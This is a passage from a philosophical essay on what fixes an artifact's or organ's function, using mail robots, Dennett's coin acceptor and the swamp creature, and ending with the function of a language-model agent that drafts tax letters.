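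The robot raises a different difficulty because several people assign it functions. Kroes makes a related objection, using the example of a coin that somebody uses to turn a screw. Searle admits that the coin is not a screwdriver, although its physical features allow it to work as one. He therefore needs to distinguish proper from accidental functions, and Kroes complains that he does not discuss this distinction. If the designer's intentions determine an object's proper function, Searle has to explain why they matter more than the user's. If the context of use determines it, whether something is a screwdriver is no longer a fact about the object as such.

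Another objection is that Searle's term "observer-relative" is misleading. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* points out that designers intentionally give a screwdriver its shape, and that designers and users intend what it does to screws. The paper objects that going further and calling its being a screwdriver observer-relative seems "either false or trivial". These intentions may be enough for Searle to end the regress, but they leave open whose intentions count. If every chain ends in a mind, the front office's robot has chains that end in its manufacturer, the director and the clerks, who want different things from it.

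### If the system maintains itself

On *organisational accounts*, claim 3 is false because the chain can form a circle. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines a function as a causal relation subject to *closure* in a self-maintaining system. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) defines it more simply as a trait's contribution to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the trait.

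The heart, for example, pumps blood, which carries oxygen and food to the muscles that move the chest. The chest draws in air, the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, and some of this oxygen keeps the heart muscle alive. This partly answers Cummins's objection to explaining a heart's presence by its pumping. Pumping helps explain why the heart still exists, though not how it first came to exist. Mossio and colleagues can therefore explain a part's presence by what it does without appealing to selection.

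The account also excludes the heart's noise, because thumping does not help to keep the heart alive. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, identify biological functions with constraints that depend on one another. A constraint is roughly something that channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up in it, as an artery channels blood. Oxygen presumably has no function either, because it is part of the flow.

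Christensen and Bickhard explain in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* how such a system could supply a standard. On their account, a norm for a part is a limit on its behaviour beyond which the organisation of the whole breaks down. For example, a resting person's heart can beat sixty or eighty times a minute, but the person will die if it beats only five times. This limit depends on how the body works, and it would exist even if nobody valued the person's life. That would explain why the ratcatcher judges the rat's heart by the rat's survival.

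This standard also allows some failures to matter more than others. Christensen and Bickhard complain that a selection theory treats mild short sight and total heart failure alike, as departures from what selection favoured. Heart failure kills a monkey. Short sight may make it harder for the monkey to find fruit or read other monkeys' intentions, but it may compensate by listening more carefully or have powerful allies. How serious the failure is depends on the monkey's present situation.

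On this view, biologists stop tracing functions at the organism because an animal's parts keep it going and it keeps them going, so it does not need to be for anything. Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that Kant distinguished organisms from artifacts in a similar way. A knife's purpose comes from its maker or user, while the parts of an organism are means and ends for one another.

One objection is that simpler things also maintain themselves. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises wax, which feeds the flame, and draws in fresh air. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that closure is present in many simple systems that nobody considers alive. Mossio and colleagues also require the system to be *differentiated*, which presumably means having distinct parts that contribute in different ways. This may exclude the flame, but it does not explain why distinct parts should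 turn a process that merely continues into one that is supposed to continue. Mossio and Bich accept that it is controversial whether simpler systems determine themselves in this way.

Reproduction is another difficulty, because an animal's ovaries have a function but contribute little to keeping that animal alive. A defender can treat parents and offspring as one continuing organisation, which the ovaries help to maintain. For at least some organs, the relevant system is then larger than the individual animal.

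### Whether a tax agency maintains itself

If the tax agency also maintains itself, it could give the robot a function in the same way. The robot speeds up casework, the agency collects more tax, the treasury funds the agency, and the agency buys the robot a new battery.

But the parts of an agency depend on it much less than the parts of a body depend on the body. Christensen and Bickhard begin their paper with Aristotle's remark that a hand separated from the body is not a true hand. A heart soon dies outside a body, but if the agency closed, a dealer would buy the robot and the caseworkers would look for other jobs. The agency keeps a caseworker employed, but it does not keep her alive as her body keeps her heart alive. Much of the circle also runs outside the agency, through the treasury, the power company and the battery factory, so perhaps the system that maintains itself is the state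 or the whole economy.

Mossio and Bich allow that ecosystems and partnerships between species might have closure, but they think closure is highly unlikely outside biology. If they are right, the agency is not self-maintaining in the required sense.

Relaxing the requirement has odd results. Suppose that lost files lead to complaints, and that the legislature responds to complaints by increasing the agency's budget. Taking files to the wrong floor would then help maintain the agency, which maintains the robot, so the relaxed account would make this one of the robot's functions. Yet the inspector would still report it as a fault. What keeps an institution going can differ from what anyone wants it to do, which is a good reason not to treat agencies as organisms.

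The other option is that the robot's function comes from the people who use it. Nahas defends a view of this kind, on which organisms are the ultimate source of purpose. On his account, to state a thing's function is to explain why it takes part in a goal-directed activity and so contributes to an agent's goal. The robot then has a function because it helps people do what they want. But the director and the clerks are both organisms, and they want different things from it. The organisational account gives a reason to prefer one containing system for a heart but not for the robot.

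### The coin acceptor and its new owners

Dennett denies that even minds have original purposes. His main example is the coin acceptor that moves from the United States to Panama, which he calls a *two-bitser* because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a physical state he labels Q and accepts the coin. Slugs of a certain kind put it into Q just as reliably. Nothing in the physics makes the quarters correct and the slugs errors. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, builders, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

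After ten years of service, the device goes to Panama, where a quarter-balboa puts it into the same state that a U.S. quarter did. This state might still mean that a U.S. quarter is present, in which case the device has made a mistake, or it might now mean that a quarter-balboa is present. Dennett imagines adding a counter that reads 1,435,792 when the device arrives, and asks whether this record of its past work would make the old meaning more likely. He thinks it would not, provided that the new owner chose the device for detecting quarter-balboas.

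The example resembles the case of the mail robots.

| | Coin acceptor | Mail robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | The coin's weight, thickness, diameter and metal | The room number, the map and obstacles |
| First setting | In the United States, accepting a quarter is correct | In the tax agency, taking a short cut is an advantage |
| Second setting | In Panama, accepting a quarter is an error | In the front office, a short cut away from the windows is a failure |
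| What is the same inside | Everything, apart from wear | Everything |
| What differs | Which coins the owners want | What the agency wants from the rounds |

In both cases, the same behaviour succeeds in one setting and fails in the other. But in Panama the meaning of the device's internal state seems to change too, whereas the robot's label "214" stands for room 214 in every building and only the reason for going there differs.

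The front office's robot is also a harder case than the coin acceptor for anyone who believes in function simpliciter, meaning function that isn't relative to a wider system. They could say that the coin acceptor's function changed when it went from the United States to Panama. But a change of function isn't enough to explain the robot, which is a courier and a decoy on the same round.

### Whether people's purposes are borrowed too

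The philosopher Jerry Fodor told Dennett that the coin acceptor was irrelevant to the study of minds, because artifacts have only the meanings that people give them. Many philosophers, including Searle, agree with Fodor. Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the device.

Dennett first imagines a man called Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then takes Jones to another planet, which has animals called schmorses instead of horses. Only trained biologists can tell the two apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, does he mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about what Jones really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need not be one, just as there is none for the coin acceptor.

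His other example is a robot built by someone who wants to survive until the year 2401. The owner hibernates inside it, so he cannot give it instructions. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. According to Dennett's opponents, all of this robot's purposes are still borrowed from its owner, however sophisticated it becomes.

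But Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. We stand to our genes roughly as the robot stands to its owner, so if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too. Genes can't be the original source of any purpose, because they don't think or want anything. Natural selection designed us, but it has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett says that if anything deserves to be called the original source, natural selection does, because its apparent purposes derive from nothing further. However, it had no intentions that could have been recorded.

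In a later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett quotes one of Darwin's nineteenth-century critics, who mocked the idea that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin showed exactly this. Variants that worked badly disappeared, and the ones that remain look as if somebody had chosen them for good reasons. If this is right, claim 2 is false, because things can get functions from a process that has no function itself.

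Dennett concludes that we should stop expecting one determinate answer to what a thing is for. The panda's thumb, for example, is an enlarged wrist bone that now works as a thumb, and he thinks there is no further fact about which of the two it really is. The same applies to things with known designers. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. The maker's intention settles which of the two it is only if we decide that it should.

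This conclusion weakens Dennett's verdict about Panama, where the new owner's choice gave the device its function. He admits that the choice is just another event in the device's history, and that the owner may be a fool. He thinks we get more reliable results by looking at what the device does well. Millikan holds that history fixes function, so his position is further from hers than his verdict suggests.

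The argument from the hibernating owner also has a gap. Suppose a couple have a son because they want somebody to take over their farm, and he becomes a dentist. Their purpose explains why he exists, but it doesn't follow that his purposes are borrowed from theirs. Searle already accepts that biology produces intentionality, and denies only that it depends on an observer. In Petersen's terms, a purpose can be intrinsic without being original. Dennett himself says that people can ignore the interests of their genes and choose their own highest good.

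To close the gap, Dennett also needs to claim that what we mean and want depends on interpretation, as the meaning of state Q does. The case of Jones supports this only for readers who already doubt that there is a fact about what Jones believes. Dennett concedes that he has not refuted his opponents. He also grants that what a thing is for is sometimes obvious, and he denies a fact of the matter only where more than one interpretation is well supported. This position is weaker than the no-privilege claim. It allows that the heart is for pumping, but it does support the no-privilege claim for the front office's robot, because at least two interpretations of the robot are well supported.

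### Whether the chain needs an end

A regress is *vicious* if nothing in the series can have a property unless something further along already has it. Suppose that everyone in a village has only the money that a neighbour has lent them. If there is no first lender, nobody has any money. Other series are harmless. Every whole number has a successor, so the series never ends, but whether 7 is odd doesn't depend on any later number.

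Cummins is right that the robot's contribution to casework does not have to derive from any larger system, so the series of wider systems poses no problem for it.

The standard by which people judge the robot is more like the money. If nobody wanted files to arrive, cases to close, or anything else that depends on the robot, there would be no reason to say it was supposed to deliver files. So the standard does need a source, but the source need not be at the top of the chain. The caseworker wants the file on her desk, and this is enough to make a wrong delivery a failure. She can want the file without knowing what the state is for, and even if the state is for nothing. Claim 2 is therefore false for machines, even if Dennett is right that her wants began with a process that wanted nothing.

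This solves the regress without giving the robot a function independent of any wider system. People can want things from the robot at any link in the chain, and the systems they belong to can supply different standards at the same time. The director in the front office wants the robot to pass the windows at three o'clock, while a clerk upstairs wants it to bring his lunch straight to him. If it takes the short cut, it meets the clerk's standard but not the director's. The director can overrule the clerk, but her authority comes from the agency, so it settles which standard applies only for someone who has already chosen the agency as the system that counts.

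## Broken, reassigned and duplicated machines as tests of the views

The director and the clerk disagree about a robot that works and has a job. Such a machine's history and present role usually indicate the same function, because people tend to buy machines for the work they then give them. Finding out which of the two determines a function requires cases in which they differ, and four variants of the tax agency's robot provide them.

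1. Its wheels have seized. It stands in the corridor with a file on its tray, waiting for a technician.
2. It has become a doorstop. The agency now keeps its files on computers, and for a year the staff have used the robot, which still works, to hold open the archive door.
3. It works, but it stands unused in a store.
4. It is a chance duplicate. Lightning strikes a scrap heap, and the pieces happen to end up as an exact copy of a mail robot. Nobody made it, and nobody has found it yet.

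The main accounts of function give these verdicts on what each robot is for.

| What fixes function | Seized wheels | Doorstop | In a store | Chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing's own arrangement | Carrying mail | Carrying mail | Carrying mail | Carrying mail |
| Its designer's intention | Carrying mail | Carrying mail | Carrying mail | Nothing |
| Past selection or copying | Carrying mail | Carrying mail, and also holding the door if choosing a thing counts as selecting it | Carrying mail | Nothing |
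| Contribution to a capacity of a containing system (Cummins) | Nothing in casework | Holding the door | Nothing, or something in the store's business | Nothing yet |
| Contribution to a self-maintaining system | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contribution to a system's goal | Carrying mail if the robot's type counts, otherwise nothing | Carrying mail if its type counts, otherwise holding the door | Carrying mail if its type counts, otherwise nothing | Nothing, unless likeness alone makes it a mail robot |

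The row for self-maintaining systems is based on the assumption that an agency does not keep its parts in existence as a body does, so the account applies better to hearts than to the parts of an agency.

### The doorstop and the store

If the archive door swings shut, the staff blame the robot, but nobody would notice if its camera stopped working. This suggests that the robot is now for holding the door. Someone who judges function by design can reply that it is a mail robot that people use as a doorstop. The staff would probably accept this description too, and Kroes's distinction between what a thing is for and what kind of thing it is explains why.

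The robot's present role therefore seems to determine its function, but how it came to have that role also matters. Suppose its battery had died on its rounds and it had rolled to a stop against the archive door, so that caseworkers reached the shelves a little faster that afternoon. On Cummins's definition, holding the door was already its function relative to that afternoon's traffic, although most people would call it luck. A year later, somebody pushes the robot back against the door every morning because it holds the door well, and nobody would call that luck. The robot does the same thing on both days, and only its recent history has changed.

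Kitamura and Mizoguchi's definition of function fits this case. They define a function as the role a device's behaviour plays in a context with a goal, and they accept that applying the definition requires looking back to when somebody set the goal. For the doorstop, that was a year ago, long after the robot left the factory.

The robot in the store has no such role now. A follower of Cummins could say that it still has the capacity to carry mail. Kitamura and Mizoguchi distinguish in this way between an *actual function*, which a device performs while somebody uses it, and a *capacity function*, which is its ability to do so. But they add that nobody could list all of a device's capacity functions, and holding doors is presumably one of the robot's. Its capacities alone do not explain why a customer can demand a refund if it fails to carry an envelope, but not if it fails to hold a door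 open.

A better answer is that the store belongs to a dealer's business. The dealer can sell the robot as a mail robot partly because it can carry mail, so this ability contributes to the business. This answer no longer works once the dealer dies and everyone forgets the store. On the relational claim, the robot then has no function. This is less odd than it sounds, since nobody is waiting for it to do anything. Someone who finds it fifty years later will still call it an old mail robot, but they will be describing its past.

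### Malfunction

The seized robot is a bigger problem for Cummins, whose first condition requires a part to be able to perform its function. The robot cannot carry an envelope, so carrying envelopes is not its function, just as pumping is not the function of a heart too diseased to pump. But then the robot is not malfunctioning, and the technician has no fault to repair.

Millikan thinks every account based on what a thing can do now goes wrong here. Some philosophers treat defective things as members of their category only by courtesy. She answers that being defective is different from being a borderline case. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book, but it is not a defective book. Similarly, the seized robot is a defective courier, not a borderline one. Hennig goes further in *Constituent Functions*, saying that his hair dryer would have its function even if it had always been broken.

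#### Functions of types

One reply is that functions belong to types of thing. For Hennig, a thing's function is what things of its kind typically do, whether or not this one can do it. He doesn't use "typically" to mean "usually", since fertilising eggs belongs in a general description of what sperm cells do even though most never fertilise one. He also separates having a function from functioning. All hair dryers are equally for drying hair, but some dry it better than others, and we can judge each against an imaginary hair dryer that works perfectly. The seized robot scores zero on the corresponding scale for mail robots, whereas the scale doesn't apply to the chair beside it.

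This works only if something puts the seized robot in the type "mail robot". Millikan asks what a thing would have to share with working can openers to be a can opener that doesn't work, and thinks the question absurd. The robot's membership in the type depends either on its history, if it belongs because a factory built it from the plans for mail robots, or on people now treating it as a mail robot. The choice of standard is also open. Hennig reports that the philosopher Ingvar Johansson, whose account he is revising, thinks convention always determines which specimen serves as the prototype. For the front office's robot, one could choose a perfect courier or a perfect decoy.

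#### Expected contributions

Another reply appeals to what one would expect the robot to do rather than what it can do. If "expect" means "predict", the reply fails, because nobody who has seen the wheels would predict that the robot will deliver anything. Basing the prediction on mail robots in general would repeat the appeal to types.

A looser version holds that a thing is for whatever it tends to bring about. Wright analysed goal-directed behaviour in terms of such tendencies, and Millikan objects that he can say how strong the tendency must be only by drawing an arbitrary line. Suppose that a robot had to deliver at least half of its files to count as a courier. As its wheels rusted, it would become a worse courier, but once it delivered fewer than half, it would no longer be a courier at all, and its failure to deliver files would no longer count as a malfunction.

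#### Standards set by the containing system

"Expect" can also mean "count on", as when a manager expects her staff at nine. The caseworkers still expect the robot to bring their files in this sense. The registry keeps printing labels for it, and the files pile up because nobody has arranged another way to move them. The robot is still the agency's courier, just as a goalkeeper who hurts his arm during a match is still the goalkeeper until the coach replaces him, and is still responsible for stopping shots he can no longer reach.

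This reply drops Cummins's condition that a part must be able to do its job, but it keeps the relational claim, because the standard comes from how the agency works now. It also covers a robot that arrives from the factory with its wheels seized. One might object that the robot occupies the place only because somebody once gave it the job. That explains how it got there, but people would still be waiting for their files even if everyone forgot this history.

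The reply fails once the agency hires a clerk to carry the files and moves the seized robot into the storeroom. Nobody relies on the robot any longer, yet it is still broken. A defender can't rescue the reply by saying that "broken" now means only that the robot couldn't carry mail if asked, because it couldn't make coffee either, and nobody calls it broken for that. We need the robot's history, or at least its build, to single out carrying mail. So malfunction refutes Cummins's first condition, but it counts against the relational claim only for machines that are out of service.

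Historical accounts have trouble with a different case, in which a machine fails by the standard of its design but works better in its current role. Suppose that the wheels of the robot at the archive door seize. It used to creep forward when the door pressed against it, and now it stays put, which delights the staff. A historical theorist can say that it is a broken mail robot that happens to make a good doorstop. Hennig says much the same of his hair dryer, which works better as a paperweight, and he concludes that one can only measure how well a thing functions *as* something. But the manager deciding whether to call a technician needs to know how well the robot works as a doorstop, and that standard comes from its use at the archive door, not from its history.

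### The swamp creature

Suppose the lightning produces a duplicate of a living person instead of a robot. Philosophers call this duplicate a swamp creature, after Donald Davidson's story in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and turns it into a replica of him. The creature has no parents and belongs to no species, so it has no evolutionary history. But its heart beats, blood reaches its muscles, and it walks out of the swamp.

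The creature is used to argue against historical accounts. Its heart has the same structure as an ordinary person's and does the same work in the same kind of body, so it seems obvious that this heart is for pumping blood. But it was not modelled on any earlier heart, and nothing selected it, so on a historical account it has no function. If it is in fact for pumping blood, hearts cannot get their function from their history.

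Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence and that many people find it wrong. On her view, the creature's heart is not for pumping, its eyes are not for finding its way about, and its scratching has no purpose when it scratches an itch. She compares the case to fool's gold, which competent English speakers have mistaken for gold. The creature's heart has all the marks by which people recognise a purpose, but it lacks what those marks normally indicate. In the actual world, nothing remotely as complex as a person has ever come about by chance, so people who rely on these marks are never wrong. The marks are like the red of litmus paper, which reliably indicates an acid but does not make the liquid acidic.

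The comparison is weak in one respect, because no test could distinguish the creature's heart from an ordinary one, and the two will never behave differently. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing a sample, and the result explains why they behave differently in a furnace. The comparison is better if what matters is how the shared features arose. Ordinary hearts are good at pumping because earlier hearts pumped, while the creature's heart is good at it by coincidence. Whether this is enough to deny the creature's heart a function depends on what one wants the notion of function to explain.

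Accepting the consequence creates a serious difficulty for Millikan. She says that the creature falls under no norms and none of its parts could be defective. Suppose one of its heart valves begins to leak. The creature becomes short of breath and goes to a doctor, who hears the leak and recommends an operation. On Millikan's theory, the doctor may be right that the creature will die without the operation, but she is wrong if she adds that the valve is not doing what it is for.

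The view also has an unwelcome consequence for the creature's mind. Millikan holds that intentions depend on proper functions too, so the creature presumably does not intend to see the doctor either, although it makes an appointment and keeps it.

Suppose the creature has a daughter. Her heart is a copy of her parent's, and she exists partly because that heart pumped blood and kept her parent alive. By Millikan's rough definition, the daughter's heart is for pumping and her parent's is not, even if the two hearts are equally healthy and work in the same way. A historical theorist can accept this, because some heart in any lineage must be the first to have a function, but a doctor who treated both would have no use for the distinction.

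Cummins's followers can attribute a function to the creature's heart, because it contributes to circulation from the first beat. Those who derive functions from self-maintaining systems can do so too, since the heart and the rest of the body keep each other alive. They can also explain why the leaking valve is a failure.

Few people, however, would insist that the robot's duplicate, lying undiscovered on a scrap heap, is for carrying mail. The relational claim would lead one to expect this, because a mail robot needs an office as its containing system and the duplicate isn't in one, whereas a heart comes with a body around it. On Cummins's account, the duplicate's wheels already have the function of moving it, because the duplicate is their containing system, but the duplicate as a whole has no function yet.

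The case of the three agencies lacked a pair of robots with the same history and different roles, and chance duplicates may not supply one either. Suppose that lightning makes two duplicates at the same moment, one in the tax agency's mail room and one in the front office of the intelligence agency. Neither has any past. By the end of the week, the first is delivering files and the second is passing the windows at ten and at three. Their functions now seem to differ, but so do their histories, because somebody in each building found a machine and gave it a job. Dennett's coin acceptor acquired its function in Panama in the same way. In the first minute, before anybody noticed them, the duplicates had the same history, but hardly anyone would say that they had different functions. A machine seldom has a role in an organisation without at least a short history of people giving it that role,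 so it may be impossible to find two machines that differ only in their roles.

### How people assign functions

These arguments rely on what most people would say, and psychologists have tested some of these judgments. In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) told people about an object made for one purpose, such as making tea, but now used for another, such as watering flowers. They then asked whether it was a teapot or a watering can. In the first of their three experiments, adults went by what the object was made for, which replicated an unpublished result from 1995.

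German and Johnson (2002) reached a similar conclusion about adults. *Purposes in Law and in Life* (Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) cites both papers for this finding and illustrates the method with an object called a tog, which its inventor created to catch bugs and its present owner uses to collect raindrops. People in such experiments consistently said the object was for what its inventor intended.

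Psychologists disagree about when children begin to reason in this way. Casler and Kelemen (2005) report that five-year-olds think a device for stretching clothes is really for stretching clothes, even if somebody uses it every day to exercise a bad back. They cite German and Johnson, and Matan and Carey, for the finding that children of this age also name the device after its original use. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) cite the same two papers for the opposing view that an explicit grasp of design comes only after age five. Before then, on this view, children may accept any goal they see somebody pursue with the object, provided its mechanism suits that use and the original one equally well.

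Later experiments with adults gave a different result. Almeida and colleagues describe one in which a community decides together to stop using certain metal tubes as drinking straws and to use them only as wind chimes. Participants then tended to say that the tubes were for making sounds. Here a whole community changed how it used the object, whereas in the tog experiment only one owner did.

Almeida and colleagues ran their own test with 145 people in the United States. In one story, Lord Bacon builds a wall round his estate to protect poor neighbours from land mines. Over the years he comes to despise the poor and begins to use the wall to keep out everyone but nobles. Other versions replaced the wall with a rule against trespassing, or began with the bad purpose and ended with the good one. Participants rated their agreement with each purpose on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed more strongly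 with the present purpose than with the original one, by a margin far too large to be explained by chance. It made no detectable difference whether the purpose was good or bad, or whether the story was about an object or a rule. A second experiment, with 150 lawyers and law students in Brazil, used only the rules and again found a preference for present use.

Lord Bacon is one person, like the owner of the tog, so community practice cannot explain why people went by his present use of the wall. A more likely explanation is that he built the wall himself, and people may allow a maker to change his mind about what something is for. Matan and Carey also asked what kind of thing an object was, while the later experiments asked about its purpose. If Kroes is right to separate the two, a teapot can be for watering flowers and still be a teapot, so the results do not conflict.

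A larger set of experiments supports the idea that both design and use matter. *From Artifacts to Human Lives* (Prinzing, Rose and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 3,430 participants in total. In the first, 1,170 participants read four short stories each, about the same category of thing. The stories independently varied whether somebody had designed the thing for a certain use and whether people now used it that way. Participants rated a statement such as "The purpose of the Jolly Candy company is to sell rocket pops" from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effects in points on that scale.

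| Category | Effect of original design | Effect of present use |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Institutions | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| Human lives | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| Sacred objects | 3.20 | 1.02 |
| Animals | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Body parts | 2.09 | 1.22 |

For artifacts, design and use counted about equally. This fits German, Truxaw and Defeyter's (2007) view that people work out what an artifact is for partly from what they know about its makers' and users' goals.

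In the third study, with 1,124 participants, Prinzing and colleagues switched the people who created a thing and the people who used it. For institutions, the owner's aim mattered most, whether the owner was the founder or had taken over later. It raised agreement by 3.19 points, compared with 1.54 for anyone else's aim. For artifacts, ownership made no such difference. In the front office case, this suggests that most people would let the intelligence agency decide what the office is for, but would still give the manufacturer a say in what the robot is for.

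The second study is the closest to the case of the seized robot. It compared things that were very good at what people used them for with things that were very bad at it. When a thing was bad at a use, people agreed less that this use was its purpose, but only by about one point on average, much less than the effect of design or use on artifacts. This suggests that people don't treat ability as a strict requirement, which is a problem for Cummins's first condition. The study didn't test malfunction directly, though, because nobody had designed these things for the use in question, and a thing can be bad at a use without being broken.

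#### What such experiments can settle

Experiments like these show which features people rely on when they apply a word. They are evidence against the claim that "function" in ordinary English means only the designer's purpose, or only present use. They also bear on the duplication argument, whose second premise relied on what people would presumably say about the three robots. The results for artifacts suggest that, if one factory designed all three as couriers, many people would agree both that the decoy is for carrying mail and that it is for deceiving watchers.

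The experiments cannot show that a theoretical definition such as Millikan's is wrong, because it concerns what underlies the marks people use to identify functions. Similarly, a survey in which most people called whales fish would be good evidence only about how people use the word "fish". The samples are also narrow. The agreement between the Brazilian lawyers and the American participants is encouraging because they differ in both country and profession, but two groups are too few to show how people in general assign functions.

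People's attitudes matter more directly if their acceptance helps to give a thing its function, as Searle thinks it does for money. But then the relevant attitudes are those of the people who use the thing. The opinions of participants in an experiment do not help to make Lord Bacon's wall a wall for keeping out the poor. Almeida and colleagues claim only that judges have some reason to understand a rule's purpose as ordinary people would, because rules have to guide ordinary people, though other reasons may outweigh it.

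### Whether there are several notions of function

The ratings suggest that people use more than one notion of purpose. When a sacred object had one original purpose and a different present use, the average rating fell in the middle of the scale, but most participants strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. Prinzing and colleagues checked whether some people always went by design and others always by use, and found that this did not explain the split. They suggest that each person may have two concepts, what a thing was made for and what people now use it for, and may apply either one at different times.

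Pluralists about function think that several such notions are legitimate. Kitamura and Mizoguchi take this view of engineering, where they found many definitions with no clear relation between them. Engineers often speak of a device *performing* a function, while philosophers speak of its *having* one. Kitamura and Mizoguchi think these two ways of speaking, which look contradictory, refer to different things that are both real. Their aim is practical, because engineers who use different definitions to record what devices do cannot easily use one another's records. In one of their examples, a heat exchanger moves heat from one fluid to another. Its function in a power plant is to give heat, and in a car engine it is to remove heat. An engineer who recorded only the function would miss that the behaviour is the same in both.

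Millikan grants that "function" might have turned out to cover more than one thing, as "jade" covers two minerals. But she thinks a single phenomenon, a history of the right sort, lies behind nearly all cases where people speak of a thing's function. The doorstop and the swamp creature make this hard to accept unless the history can be very short or the judgments about them are mistaken.

Pluralism resolves much of the dispute. The robot at the archive door is for carrying mail in one sense and for holding the door in another. Once both sides specify which sense they mean, they no longer disagree. An evolutionary biologist can leave the swamp creature out when explaining why animals have hearts, but a physiologist has no reason to exclude it when explaining how blood reaches the muscles.

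Pluralism about functions does not end the dispute about malfunction. Suppose a pluralist accepts both historical and causal-role functions but says that only historical functions set standards. The doctor who treats the swamp creature's leaking valve then has no standard to appeal to, and neither do the caseworkers waiting for a robot that nobody designed and that never worked. If the pluralist replies that a present system can also set standards, Millikan will disagree. Both sides mean the same thing by "malfunction" and are talking about the same valve, so their disagreement is not merely verbal.

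A pluralist who accepts both the historical and causal-role notions of function also cannot say without qualification that a machine's function is relative to the system that contains it. She has to say which notion she means, because the claim is true of the causal-role notion but false of the historical one, on which the robot in the forgotten store has a function without reference to any system it is in now.

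## What function an AI system has

Suppose the tax agency, whose files are now on computers, uses a language model to answer taxpayers' letters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an *agent* by adding software that lets it search records, open files and send messages. For each letter, the agent looks up the taxpayer's case and drafts a reply, which a caseworker reads and signs.

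One can ask what this agent is for, as with the robot. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists the usual sources of an artifact's function. Applied to the agent, these are what its developer intended, what the agency uses it for, what training selected for, and what it contributes to the work that the caseworker and model do together.

### One letter, judged five ways

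Training usually has two stages that select for different things. In *pre-training*, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In *fine-tuning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response people prefer, and its ratings guide further changes to the first network's weights.

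*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) shows that whether a model's answer succeeds depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. The paper argues that training history determines which task the model has. Pre-training alone gives a model the function of predicting text, while fine-tuning can give it the function of answering truthfully.

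A similar case at the tax agency shows how all the candidates differ. Parliament has just moved the filing deadline from 31 March to 30 April, but the agency has told the agent to answer from its official leaflet, which still gives the old date. When a taxpayer asks when her return is due, the agent drafts a polite reply that says 31 March. The caseworker has read the news, so she corrects the date and signs the letter. The taxpayer gets the right answer a day sooner than if the caseworker had written the letter herself.

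| Source of the function | What the agent is for | Whether the draft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Producing likely text | Yes: almost everything written about this tax gives 31 March |
| Fine-tuning from human feedback | Giving helpful and true answers | No: the date is wrong |
| The developer's intention | Following the customer's instructions | Yes: the agent used the leaflet |
| The agency's use | Telling taxpayers what they need to know | No |
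| Its role in the combined system | Giving the caseworker a draft that she can quickly correct | Yes |

The second row is open to some doubt because raters can only reward what they believe to be true. A rater who had not heard about the new deadline would have preferred the draft with the old one. So fine-tuning may have selected for either true answers or answers that raters believe, much as evolution may have selected frogs for either catching flies or snapping at small dark things.

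The purpose in the last row belongs to the caseworker and the agent together. Neither could get correct replies out on time alone, because she is too slow and the agent would have sent the wrong date. The agent's role can also differ from what the agency intends. If the caseworker has to sign forty drafts an hour, she may stop reading them. The agent then in effect decides what the agency tells taxpayers, although the agency's plan still describes it as a drafting aid. On Cummins's account, the agent's function has changed even though no one decided to change it. If its function depends instead on the agency's intention, the agent is still for drafting and the caseworker is no longer doing her part.

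Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, expects conflicts between an AI system's ends because the system has layers. Hardware supports computing infrastructure, which supports a trained model, which supports a service that an institution uses. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may agree, conflict or partly overlap. Fourie holds that all of them come from outside the system, just as a bed's purpose comes from outside the bed.

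It is also harder to say where the agent stops than where the robot did. If the agent is only the network, it worked properly with a bad source, but if it includes the leaflet, the agent itself was faulty. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about such systems when they ask whether the bearer of meaning is the underlying model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole assembly, or a loop of tool use over time.

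### What gives internal states their function

Researchers who study a model's internal states often say that one of them *represents* something, such as a date or a city. Many philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If so, one cannot say what a model's states represent without first deciding where their functions come from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying this information helped the system. A model's states can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text live among the things they wrote about. Fine-tuning for accuracy can meet the second, since it preserves states because they help to produce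 true answers. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training to predict text is sometimes enough. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board, because this helps it to predict the next move.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a paper for the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, rejects this appeal to history. AI systems are artifacts, so the paper derives their functions from people's intentions, in two steps:

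- A system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

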